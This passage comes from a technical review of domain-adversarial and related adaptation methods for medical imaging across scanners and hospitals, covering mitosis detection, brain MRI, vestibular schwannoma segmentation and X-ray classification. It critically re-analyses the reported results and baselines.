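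| Reference | Gradient reversal | 0.718 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| No.0 | Domain-adversarial training | 0.701 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Augmented plain detector | Standard augmentation | 0.698 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| SK | Gradient reversal | 0.671 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

All four detectors that beat the reference changed the images rather than the features. Three did so using the unlabelled GT450 images, the same extra data the reference used. Two other teams used an adversary on the features. One scored about the same as the augmented plain detector and the other scored lower, but both differed from it in many other ways, so their scores are weak evidence of the adversary's effect.

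The organisers looked for what the successful entries had in common across all four scanners, not specifically on the new ones. The top three teams all trained on outlines of each mitotic figure, whereas the official labels gave only its position. Aubreville and colleagues say they could not determine whether this helped with new scanners. Five of the top seven averaged the outputs of several networks or of several altered copies of each test image (test-time augmentation), but the organisers note that this may only reflect more work by those teams. A majority vote of the reference and the four entries above it reached 0.773, higher than any single detector, which is better evidence that combining networks helps.

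### New tumours and species

For the 2022 round, the organisers varied the tumour type, species and laboratory as well as the scanner. The training set had 405 cases from six domains, one of them unlabelled. The test set had 100 cases from ten domains and included cats, which were absent from training. The organisers reran the 2021 reference without retraining it, and its F1 of 0.513 was the lowest of all.

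The scores for individual tumour types show that the scanner was not the main difficulty. The old reference scored 0.74 on human bladder cancer but 0.23 on canine breast cancer, although the same model of scanner digitised both. It scored 0.08 on feline lymphoma. Training it to ignore differences between scanners had not prepared it for unfamiliar tissue.

The organisers also trained a new reference model, a domain-adversarial RetinaNet, on all six domains with stain augmentation. It scored 0.714, which would have placed it third among the nine teams' main entries. The winner scored 0.764 and the runner-up 0.757, but neither was significantly better than the new reference model in the organisers' statistical test.

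Gradient reversal cannot be the main reason the score rose from 0.513 to 0.714, because both versions used it. The new version had more varied training images and stain augmentation. The organisers' third baseline, which had neither an adversary nor stain augmentation, scored 0.654, but it was a different kind of network. Aubreville and colleagues do not report the new reference without its adversary, so how much gradient reversal contributed in this round is unknown.

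One of the nine teams added tumour-domain classification as an extra task, apparently without reversing the gradient, so the network learned to recognise the domain instead of discarding information about it. This team had the lowest score, 0.630, but the systems also differed in many other ways.

### Gradient reversal on a foundation model

*Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2025 round, which had 12 tumour types. Earlier rounds had tested only regions that a pathologist had picked for their many mitotic figures. This one added random regions and regions full of lookalikes. The best F1 was 0.740, and the organisers' baseline, this time a standard detector called FCOS, scored 0.688. The average F1 fell from 0.735 in the traditional regions to 0.479 among the lookalikes, mostly because of false alarms.

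Gradient reversal did appear in the second track, where the task was to tell normal mitotic figures from atypical ones, in which the chromosomes separate incorrectly. In *Adaptive Learning Strategies for Mitotic Figure Classification in MIDOG2025 Challenge*, Meng, Long and Liu (2025) kept the parameters of the pathology foundation model UNI2-h fixed and trained a classifier along with a small set of extra inputs to each layer, called visual prompts. They used gradient reversal to train the prompts to make the scanner harder to identify from the model's features.

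They compared three versions on the challenge's preliminary test set of 20 cases:

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another light form of fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.831 | 0.817 | 0.844 |
| Visual prompts + stain normalisation | 0.871 | 0.901 | 0.841 |
| Visual prompts + gradient reversal + test-time augmentation | 0.884 | 0.958 | 0.810 |

The last step raised balanced accuracy by 1.3 points, but it added gradient reversal and test-time augmentation together, so either could be responsible. The network also labeled more cells atypical, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. On the final test set, the entry scored 0.896 and came sixth of 20. The winner scored 0.908 with a general-purpose foundation model and LoRA.

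After the challenge, the organisers reran many of the submitted programs with individual parts switched off. In this track, test-time augmentation added only 0.3 points of balanced accuracy on average, and averaging several networks added 1.3. Because test-time augmentation added so little, gradient reversal may have contributed to Meng and colleagues' gain, but an average over other teams' entries cannot show whether it did. Gradient reversal acts only during training, so the organisers could not have tested it this way, and a test would require training the network again without it.

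Differences in class rates between domains may also have limited what the adversary could do here. According to *Foundation Model-Driven Classification of Atypical Mitotic Figures with Domain-Aware Training Strategies* (2025), the share of atypical figures in the training data ranges from 7.4% to 25.0% across domains. If the features matched exactly between the two most different domains, a classifier's error rates on those two domains would sum to at least 0.176. Meng and colleagues trained their model to hide the scanner, not the tumour type, but each tumour type in these collections mostly came from a single scanner, so the two are hard to separate.

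## Brain MRI from several scanners

A new slide scanner mostly changes colour and sharpness, but a new MRI protocol can change what an image shows. The choice of MRI sequence, a programme of radio pulses and timings, determines whether fluid, fat or blood looks bright or dark. Brightness also has no fixed scale, so the same tissue can have different values on two machines. *Deep Learning in Large and Multi-Site Structural Brain MR Imaging Datasets* (Bento, Fantini and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that recognised properties such as a scanner's manufacturer and field strength with over 98% accuracy. Standardising brightness is not enough to hide a scan's source. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, networks could still identify the site from maps that kept little more than the shape of the brain.

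### Outlining brain injuries with an unfamiliar sequence

Kamnitsas, Baumgartner and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation in brain lesion segmentation with adversarial networks*, reported what they believed to be the first use of domain-adversarial training on biomedical images. The task was to outline lesions in people with traumatic brain injury. The source data came from 61 patients scanned on one model of Siemens scanner, and the target data came from 41 patients scanned on another. Each patient had five MRI sequences, four of which were the same in both groups. The fifth, which shows bleeding, was gradient echo (GE) in the source and the more sensitive susceptibility-weighted imaging (SWI) in the target.

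A 3D network labelled each point of the brain as lesion or not, and a five-layer domain classifier took its features as input. The team left out the gradient reversal layer and subtracted λ times the domain loss from the segmentation loss, which gives the same gradients. They kept λ at 0 for ten passes through the data, then raised it steadily to 0.05 by the 35th pass.

Lesions fill only a small part of the brain, so the team oversampled them when training the segmentation network. They could not do the same for the target scans, which had no labels, so a domain classifier could have recognised the source scans by their excess of lesions. To prevent this, they gave the domain classifier a separate batch of randomly chosen pieces from both source and target scans. The WILDS experiment on Camelyon17 lacked this precaution.

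They adapted the network to half of the target patients, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

| Training | Dice on target patients |
|---|---|
| Source labels, with SWI put in place of GE for testing | 0.157 |
| Source labels, using only the four shared sequences | 0.597 |
| Source labels and unlabelled target scans, adversarial | 0.627 |
| Labels from half of the target patients | 0.635 |
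| Labels from the source and half of the target patients | 0.665 |

The unadapted network failed when it received SWI in place of GE. It found 80% of the lesion tissue, but less than 10% of what it marked was lesion. Dropping the unfamiliar sequence avoids this failure, so 0.597 is the realistic baseline. Adaptation added 3 points to that, closing 44% of the gap to a network with labels from both groups. Part of the benefit came from using SWI, and in the example images the adapted network found small bleeds that no other sequence showed. The gain is modest compared with the spread between patients, which was about 20 points. The team did not try the simpler method of randomly varying the contrast of the GE scans during training.

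Where Kamnitsas and colleagues attached the domain classifier mattered about as much as having one. Dice was between 0.610 and 0.613 when the classifier was connected to layer 2, 4, 8 or 10 alone, and 0.627 when it was connected to layers 4, 6, 8 and 10 together. They argue that segmentation depends on fine texture, which early layers extract, and that if only an early layer is adapted, later layers can recover the differences between scanners. Results were stable for final values of λ from 0.05 to 1, and more than a point lower at 0.02 and 2. Both comparisons required target labels, so a hospital without them could not have chosen these settings this way.

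### Replacing gradient reversal with a confusion loss

Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, wanted to pool brain scans from many studies without letting the scanner influence the result. They kept the three networks of domain-adversarial training but replaced gradient reversal with three separate updates for every batch:

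1. Update the feature extractor and task predictor to lower the task loss. The program averages this loss for each scanner separately and adds the averages, so the largest dataset does not dominate.
2. Update only the domain classifier, so that it gets better at recognising the scanner.
3. Update only the feature extractor, to lower the confusion loss: −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N). Here N is the number of scanners and pₙ is the probability that the domain classifier gives to scanner n.

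The confusion loss is lowest when the classifier gives every scanner the same probability. Gradient reversal instead raises the domain loss, which keeps growing as the classifier becomes confidently wrong. For a scan from one of two scanners, the losses are:

| Probability given to the correct scanner | Domain loss, which reversal raises | Confusion loss, which step 3 lowers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.204 |
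| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.204 |

Gradient reversal pushes the features past the point where the domain classifier performs at chance. When Dinsdale and colleagues trained a model with a gradient reversal layer on two datasets, the domain classifier's accuracy settled at 7.2%. Swapping its answers would have identified the scanner 92.8% of the time, so the features still contained information about the scanner.

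The confusion loss can only remove information that the current domain classifier has learned to use. The team therefore trained with steps 1 and 2 alone until the task loss levelled off, then updated the classifier before the features in every later batch. The extra steps raised the training time per batch from 0.88 to 1.53 seconds.

### Predicting age on three scanners

Their main test was to estimate a healthy person's age from a brain scan. The training scans came from UK Biobank (5,508), the American OASIS study (813) and the British Whitehall II study (452), each with its own model of Siemens scanner. OASIS used a field strength of 1.5 tesla and the others used 3. The table gives the average error in years on new people from each study:

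| Training on all three | Biobank | OASIS | Whitehall | Scanner accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, pooled average | 3.24 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 96% |
| Plain, scanners weighted equally | 3.55 | 3.90 | 2.62 | 98% |
| Scanner removal | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.56 | 34% |

Scanner removal also weights the scanners equally, so the fair baseline is equal weighting (the middle row). The mean of the three errors is 3.44 years with ordinary pooling, 3.36 with equal weighting and 3.28 with scanner removal, so about half of the small improvement comes from the weighting.

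Scanner accuracy tests for leakage by measuring how often a classifier trained on the frozen features identifies the correct scanner, with chance at 33%. For the last row, the team kept training the existing domain classifier instead of starting a new one, which is a weaker test than Elazar and Goldberg's. The test sets also differ in size, so always answering "Biobank" would be right for 84% of the people in them.

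Removing scanner information helped much more when data were scarce. With 452 training scans from each study, the two plain methods were nearly the same, so the comparison is cleaner. The error fell from 5.31 to 4.11 years for Biobank, from 5.80 to 4.10 for OASIS, and from 3.50 to 3.11 for Whitehall. Training on all the scans was still better, even though one study supplied most of them.

To see whether the features also suit a new scanner, the team trained on two studies and tested on the third:

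| Tested on | Plain, pooled average | Plain, equal weights | Scanner removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehall | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |
| OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |

Removal made no real difference for Whitehall and helped slightly for OASIS. The gain for Biobank is large but needs replication, because the paper reports the same error and spread, 3.38 ± 2.64, for the network trained on all three studies, including 5,508 Biobank scans. It would be surprising if a network trained without any Biobank scans did exactly as well.

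These mixed results fit a concern in *PANDA* (2026), a paper on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, that adversarial adaptation does not naturally extend to scanners unseen during development.

### Scanners with people of different ages

If one study scanned older people than another, removing scanner information from the features conflicts with predicting age, just as it conflicts with diagnosis when disease rates differ between studies. *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome* (Moyer and Golland, 2021) notes that the conflict is greatest for ages that occur at only one site.

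Dinsdale and colleagues handle this by choosing who takes part in each step. Everyone counts towards the task loss, but only people in the age range that the scanners share count towards the domain and confusion losses. They tested this by cutting down the Biobank and OASIS training sets until their ages overlapped by only 5, 10 or 15 years, then testing on people of all ages. Each cell gives the error in years for Biobank and then OASIS:

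| Shared age range | Plain training | Removal using everyone | Removal using shared ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.5 / 15.5 | 6.11 / 4.44 | 5.49 / 4.37 |
| 10 years | 9.66 / 13.6 | 4.20 / 4.29 | 3.93 / 4.04 |
| 15 years | 8.91 / 10.4 | 3.82 / 4.39 | 3.75 / 3.99 |

Removing scanner information beat plain training by a wide margin, even when the removal step used subjects of all ages. Scanner and age were strongly linked in the training data and much less so in the test data, a situation in which removal can help, according to Jones and colleagues' analysis. Restricting the removal step to ages shared across scanners helped a little more in every case. Dinsdale and colleagues attribute the failure of plain training partly to Biobank's larger size, so equal weighting may again explain some of the gain. If the scanners had no ages in common, the method would need extra scans from each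 one.

In another experiment, they used the 16 scanners of ABIDE, a multi-site autism study. Accuracy at identifying the scanner fell from 55.9% to 6.4%, about chance for 16 scanners, and age-prediction error fell at every site but one. Participants at that site were much older than at the others, as expected from Moyer and Golland's argument.

Moyer and Golland also claim that hiding the scanner limits a network to the information available from the worst scanner, even when every scanner sees the same mix of patients. They state this for features whose overall distributions match across scanners, but their proof needs the features to match within each class. Suppose one scanner produces only noise. A network could label its patients sick or healthy at random, in the right proportions, so that the overall distributions match, and still diagnose everyone from the good scanner correctly. The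 limit therefore applies to exact within-class matching, which is otherwise the safer choice.

### Removing sex and age as well

The same training scheme can hide other traits that might act as shortcuts, using a separate classifier and confusion loss for each trait. When Dinsdale and colleagues hid both sex and scanner during age prediction, a probe's accuracy at predicting sex fell from 96% to 54%, with no significant change in the error in predicted age.

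They then correlated sex with age by choosing training data in which 80% of the younger people were female and 80% of the older people were male. Using everyone's data to hide sex made training unstable after about five passes, and the error rose from 3.45 to 5.25 years on Biobank and from 4.85 to 5.62 years on OASIS. When they hid sex using only a subset with equal numbers of men and women at each age, the errors were 3.53 years on Biobank and 4.53 on OASIS, and the probe predicted sex with 54% accuracy.

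The method can also hide age, although age is a number and not a category. The team split age into one-year bins and spread each person's label over the neighbouring bins, so that guessing 65 for a 66-year-old counts as nearly right. When the main task was predicting sex, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 95.9%, while the error in recovering age from the features rose from 3.26 to 17.54 years for Biobank.

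### Outlining tissue and lesions

Dinsdale and colleagues also trained a network to separate grey matter, white matter and fluid. The labels came from standard software, not from experts.

| Training data | Dice, Biobank | Dice, OASIS | Scanner accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biobank only | 0.910 | 0.836 | |
| OASIS only | 0.874 | 0.917 | |
| Both, plain | 0.906 | 0.915 | 100% |
| Both, scanner removal | 0.910 | 0.916 | 51% |

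Pooling the labelled data already closed the gap between scanners, so removing scanner information clearly helped only when OASIS had few labels or none. Unlike Kamnitsas and colleagues, this team got the best result from a single domain classifier at the end of the network. Attaching it to the narrow middle layer lowered Dice to 0.871 and 0.882 and left the scanner fully recognisable, because their U-Net has connections that carry detail around that layer.

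A later test on new scanners was less favourable. In *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation*, Preložnik and Špiclin (2026) started from nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program that configures itself and applies strong augmentation. They trained it on images of 32 people from two scanners to outline white-matter lesions, which occur in multiple sclerosis and other diseases. They compared Dinsdale's method with their own, which attaches a classifier to each of the last three stages of the feature extractor. Their program applies the confusion loss only after a classifier has beaten chance for a set number of consecutive steps.

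| Version | Training scanners | MSSEG | Ljubljana | ISBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net without augmentation | 0.750 | 0.515 | 0.475 | 0.535 |
| Default nnU-Net | 0.773 | 0.588 | 0.523 | 0.609 |
| Dinsdale's method in nnU-Net | 0.724 | 0.564 | 0.501 | 0.588 |
| Preložnik and Špiclin's method | 0.772 | 0.635 | 0.574 | 0.674 |

The network was not trained on the collections in the last three columns. Dinsdale's method scored below the default nnU-Net in every column. But its share of false lesions was close to that of nnU-Net without augmentation, so the team may have trained it without augmentation too. In that case the first row is the fair baseline, and Dinsdale's method beat it on all three new collections.

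Preložnik and Špiclin's method gained about 5 to 7 points over the default nnU-Net on new scanners, on top of a similar gain from augmentation. In their table, the share of detected lesions that were false on the MSSEG scans rose from 28% with the default nnU-Net to 38% with their method, although they report that it limits false detections.

The gain came even though classifiers could still recognise the scanner with 100% accuracy at the first three stages, and the U-Net's connections pass those features on to the output. Trying to hide the scanner at all six stages produced much worse outlines. The team chose among these versions using labelled scans from three other scanners, which a hospital starting with two scanners would not have.

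More varied training images may help more than any change to the features. LST-AI, an ensemble trained on 491 people with an additional MRI sequence, scored 0.742 on the Ljubljana scans, compared with 0.574 for Preložnik and Špiclin's method. The two scored about the same on MSSEG, and LST-AI scored lower on ISBI.

*Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a way to vary the training images without more patients. A program takes a map of the brain's anatomy, gives each structure a random brightness, and adds distortions and artefacts to make a new image for each training step. These images often look very different from anything a real scanner would produce. In the comparison Hoffmann collected, one network trained this way to outline adult brain structures came within 0.3 Dice points of the best rival on average, across five kinds of scan including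 CT. Preložnik and Špiclin caution that fully synthetic images may not capture how varied real disease is.

### From one MRI sequence to another

The 2021 CrossMoDA challenge tested adaptation across a much larger difference (Dorent, Kujawa and colleagues, 2023, *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge*). Teams had to outline a benign tumour of the hearing and balance nerve, and both cochleas, the organs of hearing. The labelled source data were 105 T1 scans taken after an injection of contrast agent. The unlabelled target data were 105 high-resolution T2 scans, which need no injection and cost less. The organisers tested 16 entries on T2 scans from 137 other patients.

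Two teams used gradient reversal and came 15th and 16th. The median Dice scores come from the preprint of the same report, *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge* (2022):

| Place | Method | Tumour | Cochleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | nnU-Net trained with target labels | 0.925 | 0.877 |
| 1 | Image translation and self-training | 0.870 | 0.857 |
| 2 | Image translation and self-training | 0.884 | 0.806 |
| 3 | Image translation | 0.862 | 0.831 |
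| 15 | Gradient reversal | 0.017 | 0.059 |
| 16 | Gradient reversal, attached to earlier layers | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The top ten teams all translated images between the two sequences, mostly by turning the labelled T1 scans into imitation T2 scans. They usually used CycleGAN or a variant of it. One network converts a T1 scan to T2, another converts it back, and each is trained to fool a classifier that tries to tell imitation scans from real ones. Training penalises differences between the original scan and the one converted back, which discourages the networks from altering the anatomy. This is also adversarial training, but on images rather than features. The winning team trained the translation network to outline the tumour and cochleas as well, so that it would preserve their shape.

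The leading teams then trained nnU-Net on the imitation scans with the original labels. The top two used this network to label the real T2 scans and trained again on both sets. Their scores fell significantly when they left out this last step at the organisers' request.

The gradient-reversal teams used other segmentation networks, and the results table includes no unadapted network for comparison, so the challenge does not isolate the effect of reversal. But the team in 14th place, which used nnU-Net and aligned features without an adversary, also had a median tumour Dice of 0. Dorent and colleagues suggest that feature alignment failed on the tumours because tumours vary so much in position, size and brightness.

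The results probably differ from those of Kamnitsas's experiment because the domains in CrossMoDA shared no sequences. Kamnitsas's domains shared four of five, so the source labels still constrained most of what the network did with target scans. In CrossMoDA, a network could match the two sets of features without matching tumour to tumour. The challenge provides little evidence about adapting to a new scanner running the same sequence, because every scan came from one machine at one centre.

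### Diagnosing Parkinson's disease at 83 centres

The site where a scan was taken can be a direct clue to the diagnosis. In *HarmonyTM*, Souza, Stanley and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise Parkinson's disease on 1,817 scans from 83 centres with 23 types of scanner. Many centres supplied scans of only healthy people, and a few supplied scans of only patients. Half of the 43 smallest centres had fewer than five scans each.

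The team used a "travelling model", which trains at one centre after another so that no scans leave a hospital. They added Dinsdale's three steps, with scanner type as the domain, and also tried the method on pooled data:

| Training | AUC | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scanner accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, plain | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Pooled, scanner removal | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
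| Travelling, plain | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Travelling, scanner removal | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Removing scanner information raised accuracy by 4 points in the travelling model and lowered it by 1 point with pooled data. In both cases sensitivity rose and specificity fell, so part of the change is that the network predicts Parkinson's more readily. The AUC rose by 0.04 and 0.02 respectively, which suggests a small real improvement in ranking.

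The improvement may come from extra training rather than from hiding the scanner. The team trained the plain network until it converged, then ran 30 more rounds that included further training on the diagnosis. A fair baseline would have had the same 30 rounds without the confusion loss. The team also had no outside hospital to test on, so the figures do not show whether the network would do better on a new scanner.

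The classifier identified the scanner type with 30% accuracy, well above the one in 23 expected from uniform guessing. But it mostly predicted two common types that make up 37.5% of the test scans, so it may have been guessing from frequency. It had only one layer, and a larger classifier might have detected more scanner information.

Changes of a few points are also small next to the differences between scanners. Saqib and Horovitz (2024), in *Harmonization for Parkinson’s Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification*, studied 372 people on 11 scanners and found that classifiers trained on a single scanner had AUCs that varied widely. They also warn that ComBat, the statistical correction for site effects, can leak information from the test data into training if applied carelessly.

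Work on other conditions gives no clearer support. In *VAE deep learning model with domain adaptation, transfer learning and harmonization*, matching two collections of functional MRI scans improved autism classification compared with training on the target collection alone. But the adapted network also learned from the other collection's scans, so the benefit may come from the extra data. *An objective quantitative diagnosis of depression* used ComBat, adversarial training and another loss to reduce site differences in data from 1,182 patients and 1,260 healthy people at 24 sites. The system still did worse on a site left out of training than in ordinary ten-fold cross-validation.

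## Chest and bone radiographs from a new hospital

Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks, each trained on X-rays from a single hospital, lost 0.055 and 0.085 of AUC when tested on chest X-rays from another hospital. Several teams have since tried to recover such losses using unlabelled images from the new hospital. Most of them use the same few public collections of chest X-rays, so their results are easier to compare than those on brain MRI. But the studies differ in whether the adversary works on images or features, and in how much they relied on labels from the new hospital to choose the final model.

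### Redrawing X-rays in another hospital's style

Valliani, Gulamali and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying deep learning models on unseen medical imaging using adversarial domain adaptation*, used 868,549 chest X-rays from Beth Israel in Boston, Stanford, the NIH and San Juan Hospital in Spain. Their method is adversarial but does not use gradient reversal. Like the leading CrossMoDA entries, it translates images, redrawing labelled source X-rays in the target hospital's style. Training also penalises the translation network if a disease classifier's prediction changes when an image is redrawn. The team then took a classifier trained on the original source images, trained it further on the redrawn ones, and tested it on real images from the target hospital.

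Without adaptation, the average AUC was 78.07% on new patients from the training hospital and 71.43% at the other hospitals, a loss of 6.64 points. Adaptation raised the AUC at the other hospitals by 1.64 points, to about 73.07%, recovering 24.7% of the loss. The paper reports that adaptation "salvaged" about 25% of performance. Its discussion calls this "an improvement of 25% AUC", which is misleading because three quarters of the loss remained.

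The team tested all 12 pairings of the four hospitals, so each hospital was the source three times and the target three times. The 78.07% is therefore also the average AUC of classifiers trained on labelled images from the target hospital, which means adaptation closed about a quarter of the gap to having local labels. That share depends on how the results are averaged, and the median for the X-rays was 21%. In a parallel experiment on handwritten digits, the share was 35% when calculated from the averages (2.81 of 8.02 points), but the median was 83%.

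The gain was largest for San Juan, at 4.39 points. Valliani and colleagues estimate that getting the same benefit without adaptation would take thousands of labelled X-rays from the target hospital, and give figures of 5,845 and 8,213. Adaptation would therefore be valuable to a hospital whose radiologists have no time to label images.

The published confidence intervals make the results look more certain than they are. The interval for the AUC of 78.07% runs from 77.97% to 78.17%, but an AUC of 78% on 1,000 images is normally uncertain by about 3 points either way. The team drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 test images, and the published interval probably describes the average over those samples. That average becomes more precise with every extra sample, even though no patients have been added.

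The labels also differ between hospitals, and redrawing an image cannot correct that. To get a common task, the team grouped findings into one category, "opacity", which covers 7 labels for the NIH images and 33 for the San Juan images. Calcified pleural plaques, for example, count as opacity at San Juan but have no counterpart in the NIH list.

A further experiment suggests that such differences matter. The team trained one network on pooled labelled images from all four hospitals and measured how much its AUC varied between them. On the digits, this variance fell from 112 to 0.01 as the share of the data used for training grew from 0.1% to 100%. On the X-rays, it fell only from 26.1 to 23.8. Valliani and colleagues conclude that adding X-rays may not overcome the shift between hospitals. Alternatively, some hospitals may have noisier labels or harder cases, in which case no adaptation method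 could close the gap.

### Gradient reversal on twenty pairings

Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, tested gradient reversal on three collections of X-rays from adults and two from children, one of them from clinics in rural Bangladesh. They used each collection as the source for each of the others, giving 20 pairings. The average AUC was 0.830 without adaptation and 0.866 with DANN.

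The 0.866 is an upper limit, as the team acknowledges. For each adapted network, they report the highest AUC it reached on the target's test images at any point in training. They describe no such rule for the plain networks, so part of the 0.036 gain may come from choosing the best point in training. The test sets had only 624 to 700 images, and the AUC on a set that small can fluctuate during training even if the network is no longer improving. The team ran each pairing with only one random seed.

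The class rates favoured DANN because the team built each adult collection from 3,350 normal and 3,350 pneumonia images, which they could do only because they had the labels. In a real archive, pneumonia would be much rarer, creating the kind of mismatch in class rates that probably hurt DANN on Camelyon17.

The choice of datasets affected the results more than adaptation did. The average AUC with DANN ranged from 0.762 for the Bangladeshi X-rays as target to 0.968 for the NIH X-rays. That spread is nearly six times the average gain from adaptation. The choice of source dataset mattered less, with averages between 0.816 and 0.893.

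To find a way to predict which pairings would work, Hossain and colleagues passed each collection through a fixed pretrained network and measured how cleanly healthy and sick patients separated in its features. In all ten pairs of collections, adaptation worked better from the less separable collection to the more separable one. The researchers suggest that when a source separates cleanly, a network can succeed with a few features peculiar to that dataset, while a harder source forces it to learn broader features. Similarly, Ganin and colleagues found that adaptation between house numbers and handwritten digits helped only when the more varied house numbers were the source.

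The rule also held in eight of the ten pairs without adaptation, so it mostly reflects the collections rather than adversarial training. The researchers call their analysis exploratory because it covers only five collections. If the finding about sources holds up, a hospital could use it to choose between public training sets without labelling any of its own images.

### Elbow fractures with 80 test patients

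The largest reported gain comes from a much smaller study. Bolhassani, Furtado and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adversarial Adaptation from MURA to In-House Radiographs*, wanted to detect elbow fractures at the University of Louisville. The source was the elbow part of MURA, a public collection of bone X-rays, with 1,754 training studies. The target was 379 local patients, 80 of whom formed the test set, half with fractures. All four versions used the same ResNet-50 network:

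| Training | AUC, Louisville | AUC, MURA |
|---|---|---|
| MURA labels only | 0.647 | 0.905 |
| Louisville labels only | 0.738 | 0.525 |
| Labels from both, pooled | 0.719 | 0.845 |
| MURA labels and unlabelled Louisville images, gradient reversal | 0.831 | 0.893 |

The adversarial network used no Louisville labels in training, yet it outperformed two networks trained on about 240 labelled local cases. Its performance on MURA barely dropped. The disease rates were fairly similar, with 38% of the MURA training studies abnormal and 51% of the Louisville ones showing fractures, so matching the features did not force many errors.

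However, 80 patients give only a rough estimate. By the usual approximation, the 0.831 is uncertain by about 0.09 either way and the 0.738 by about 0.11. The gain of 0.184 over training on MURA alone is probably real, but the gain of 0.093 over training on Louisville alone could be partly or wholly due to chance. The paper reports no intervals or repeated runs, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. For example, it gives the adversarial network's accuracy as 80.65%, which would be 64.5 correct diagnoses out of 80.

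The adversarial network did need some local labels. After each pass through the data, the team measured its AUC on about 60 labelled validation cases from Louisville, and they kept the version that scored highest. This was fair because the validation cases were separate from the test cases, but the result doesn't show how well the method would work at a hospital with no labelled images.

A hospital with 300 labelled cases would probably pretrain a network on MURA and fine-tune it on its own images. Bolhassani and colleagues mention this as a standard remedy but did not include it in their comparison. Their pooled baseline also looks weak. Adding the Louisville cases to MURA lowered the AUC on MURA from 0.905 to 0.845, and the pooled network did no better at Louisville than one trained on Louisville alone. The learning rate may partly explain this, because all four versions used a schedule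 designed for DANN that starts at 0.01, 100 times the rate Hossain and colleagues used with the same optimiser.

The two datasets also have different labels. MURA marks studies as normal or abnormal, and an elbow can be abnormal without being fractured. Some of the unadapted network's poor performance at Louisville may come from having learned a slightly different task, which gradient reversal does not correct for.

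The team's implementation differs slightly from standard gradient reversal because it applies the λ schedule both in the reversal layer and to the domain loss, which scales the gradient reaching the feature extractor by λ². A tenth of the way through training, the scaling factor is 0.21 instead of 0.46, so the adversary's early effect is weaker. The difference disappears by the end of training.

### How much hospital information remains

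Unlike these three studies, Bouaziz and Chebouba trained a new classifier to check whether the features still revealed the hospital. They pretrained a ResNet-18 network on unlabelled X-rays from the NIH and Stanford by teaching it to give two altered copies of the same image similar features. One version also had a domain classifier with gradient reversal. They then froze the network, trained a linear pneumonia classifier on NIH labels, and tested it on three sets of images, including RSNA, a dataset from a pneumonia detection challenge.

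The leakage probe used 7,000 images from each of the two pretraining hospitals, so chance was 0.50. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Pretraining | Probe accuracy | AUC, RSNA | AUC, Stanford | AUC, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversary | 0.989 (0.002) | 0.780 (0.020) | 0.731 (0.055) | 0.622 (0.041) |
| With adversary | 0.850 (0.005) | 0.724 (0.096) | 0.800 (0.040) | 0.592 (0.015) |

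With the adversary, the probe's error rate rose from about 1 in 90 to about 1 in 7. The features carried less information about the hospital but were still far from invariant, and Bouaziz and Chebouba say they do not claim invariance. A difference in pneumonia rates does not explain the probe's remaining accuracy. About 0.9% of the NIH training images and 2.4% of the Stanford ones are labelled as pneumonia, so guessing the hospital from a perfect pneumonia diagnosis would be right only 50.8% of the time. Differences in other diseases may explain more.

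More information may remain than the probe detected, because the probe was linear. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to remove patients' sex, race and age from the features of chest X-ray foundation models. LEACE is a formula that guarantees no linear classifier can recover the attribute from the data used to fit the formula. A small neural network could still recover some of the information. A study that reports only a linear probe therefore can't support a claim of invariance, even if the probe performs at chance.

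Most of the improvement also came without removing information about the hospital. The AUC on RSNA was 0.674 with a network pretrained on everyday photographs and 0.780 with one pretrained on X-rays from the two hospitals, even though the probe could still identify the hospital almost perfectly after the X-ray pretraining.

Adding the adversary lowered the average AUC on RSNA by 0.056, but this gap is about as large as its standard error, so three seeds are too few to say that the adversary does harm. The adversary's average of 0.724 and standard deviation of 0.096 would fit two runs at about 0.78 and one failed run at about 0.61. They would fit equally well with runs at 0.63, 0.72 and 0.82, the best of which would beat the average without the adversary by 0.04. The team would need about 24 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

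The evidence that the adversary made training less stable is somewhat stronger, since the variance was about 24 times as large with it. But with three runs each, and assuming normally distributed scores, a ratio at least that extreme in either direction would occur about 8% of the time even if the true variances were equal.

The RSNA result has a more basic problem. Bouaziz and Chebouba describe RSNA as a held-out hospital whose images come from several institutions. According to Hossain and colleagues, the challenge took its images from the NIH collection and had radiologists add new annotations. If so, the pneumonia classifier learned from NIH labels and was tested on new labels for NIH images, not on images from a new hospital. Hiding the difference between NIH and Stanford images would probably not help on that test.

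The Stanford images are a better test because the pneumonia classifier was trained without labels from that hospital. The adversary raised the AUC there from 0.731 to 0.800, but only 8 of the 202 Stanford test images show pneumonia, so an AUC of 0.80 is uncertain by about 0.19 either way. The NIH results are nearly as hard to interpret because that test set has only 27 pneumonia cases.

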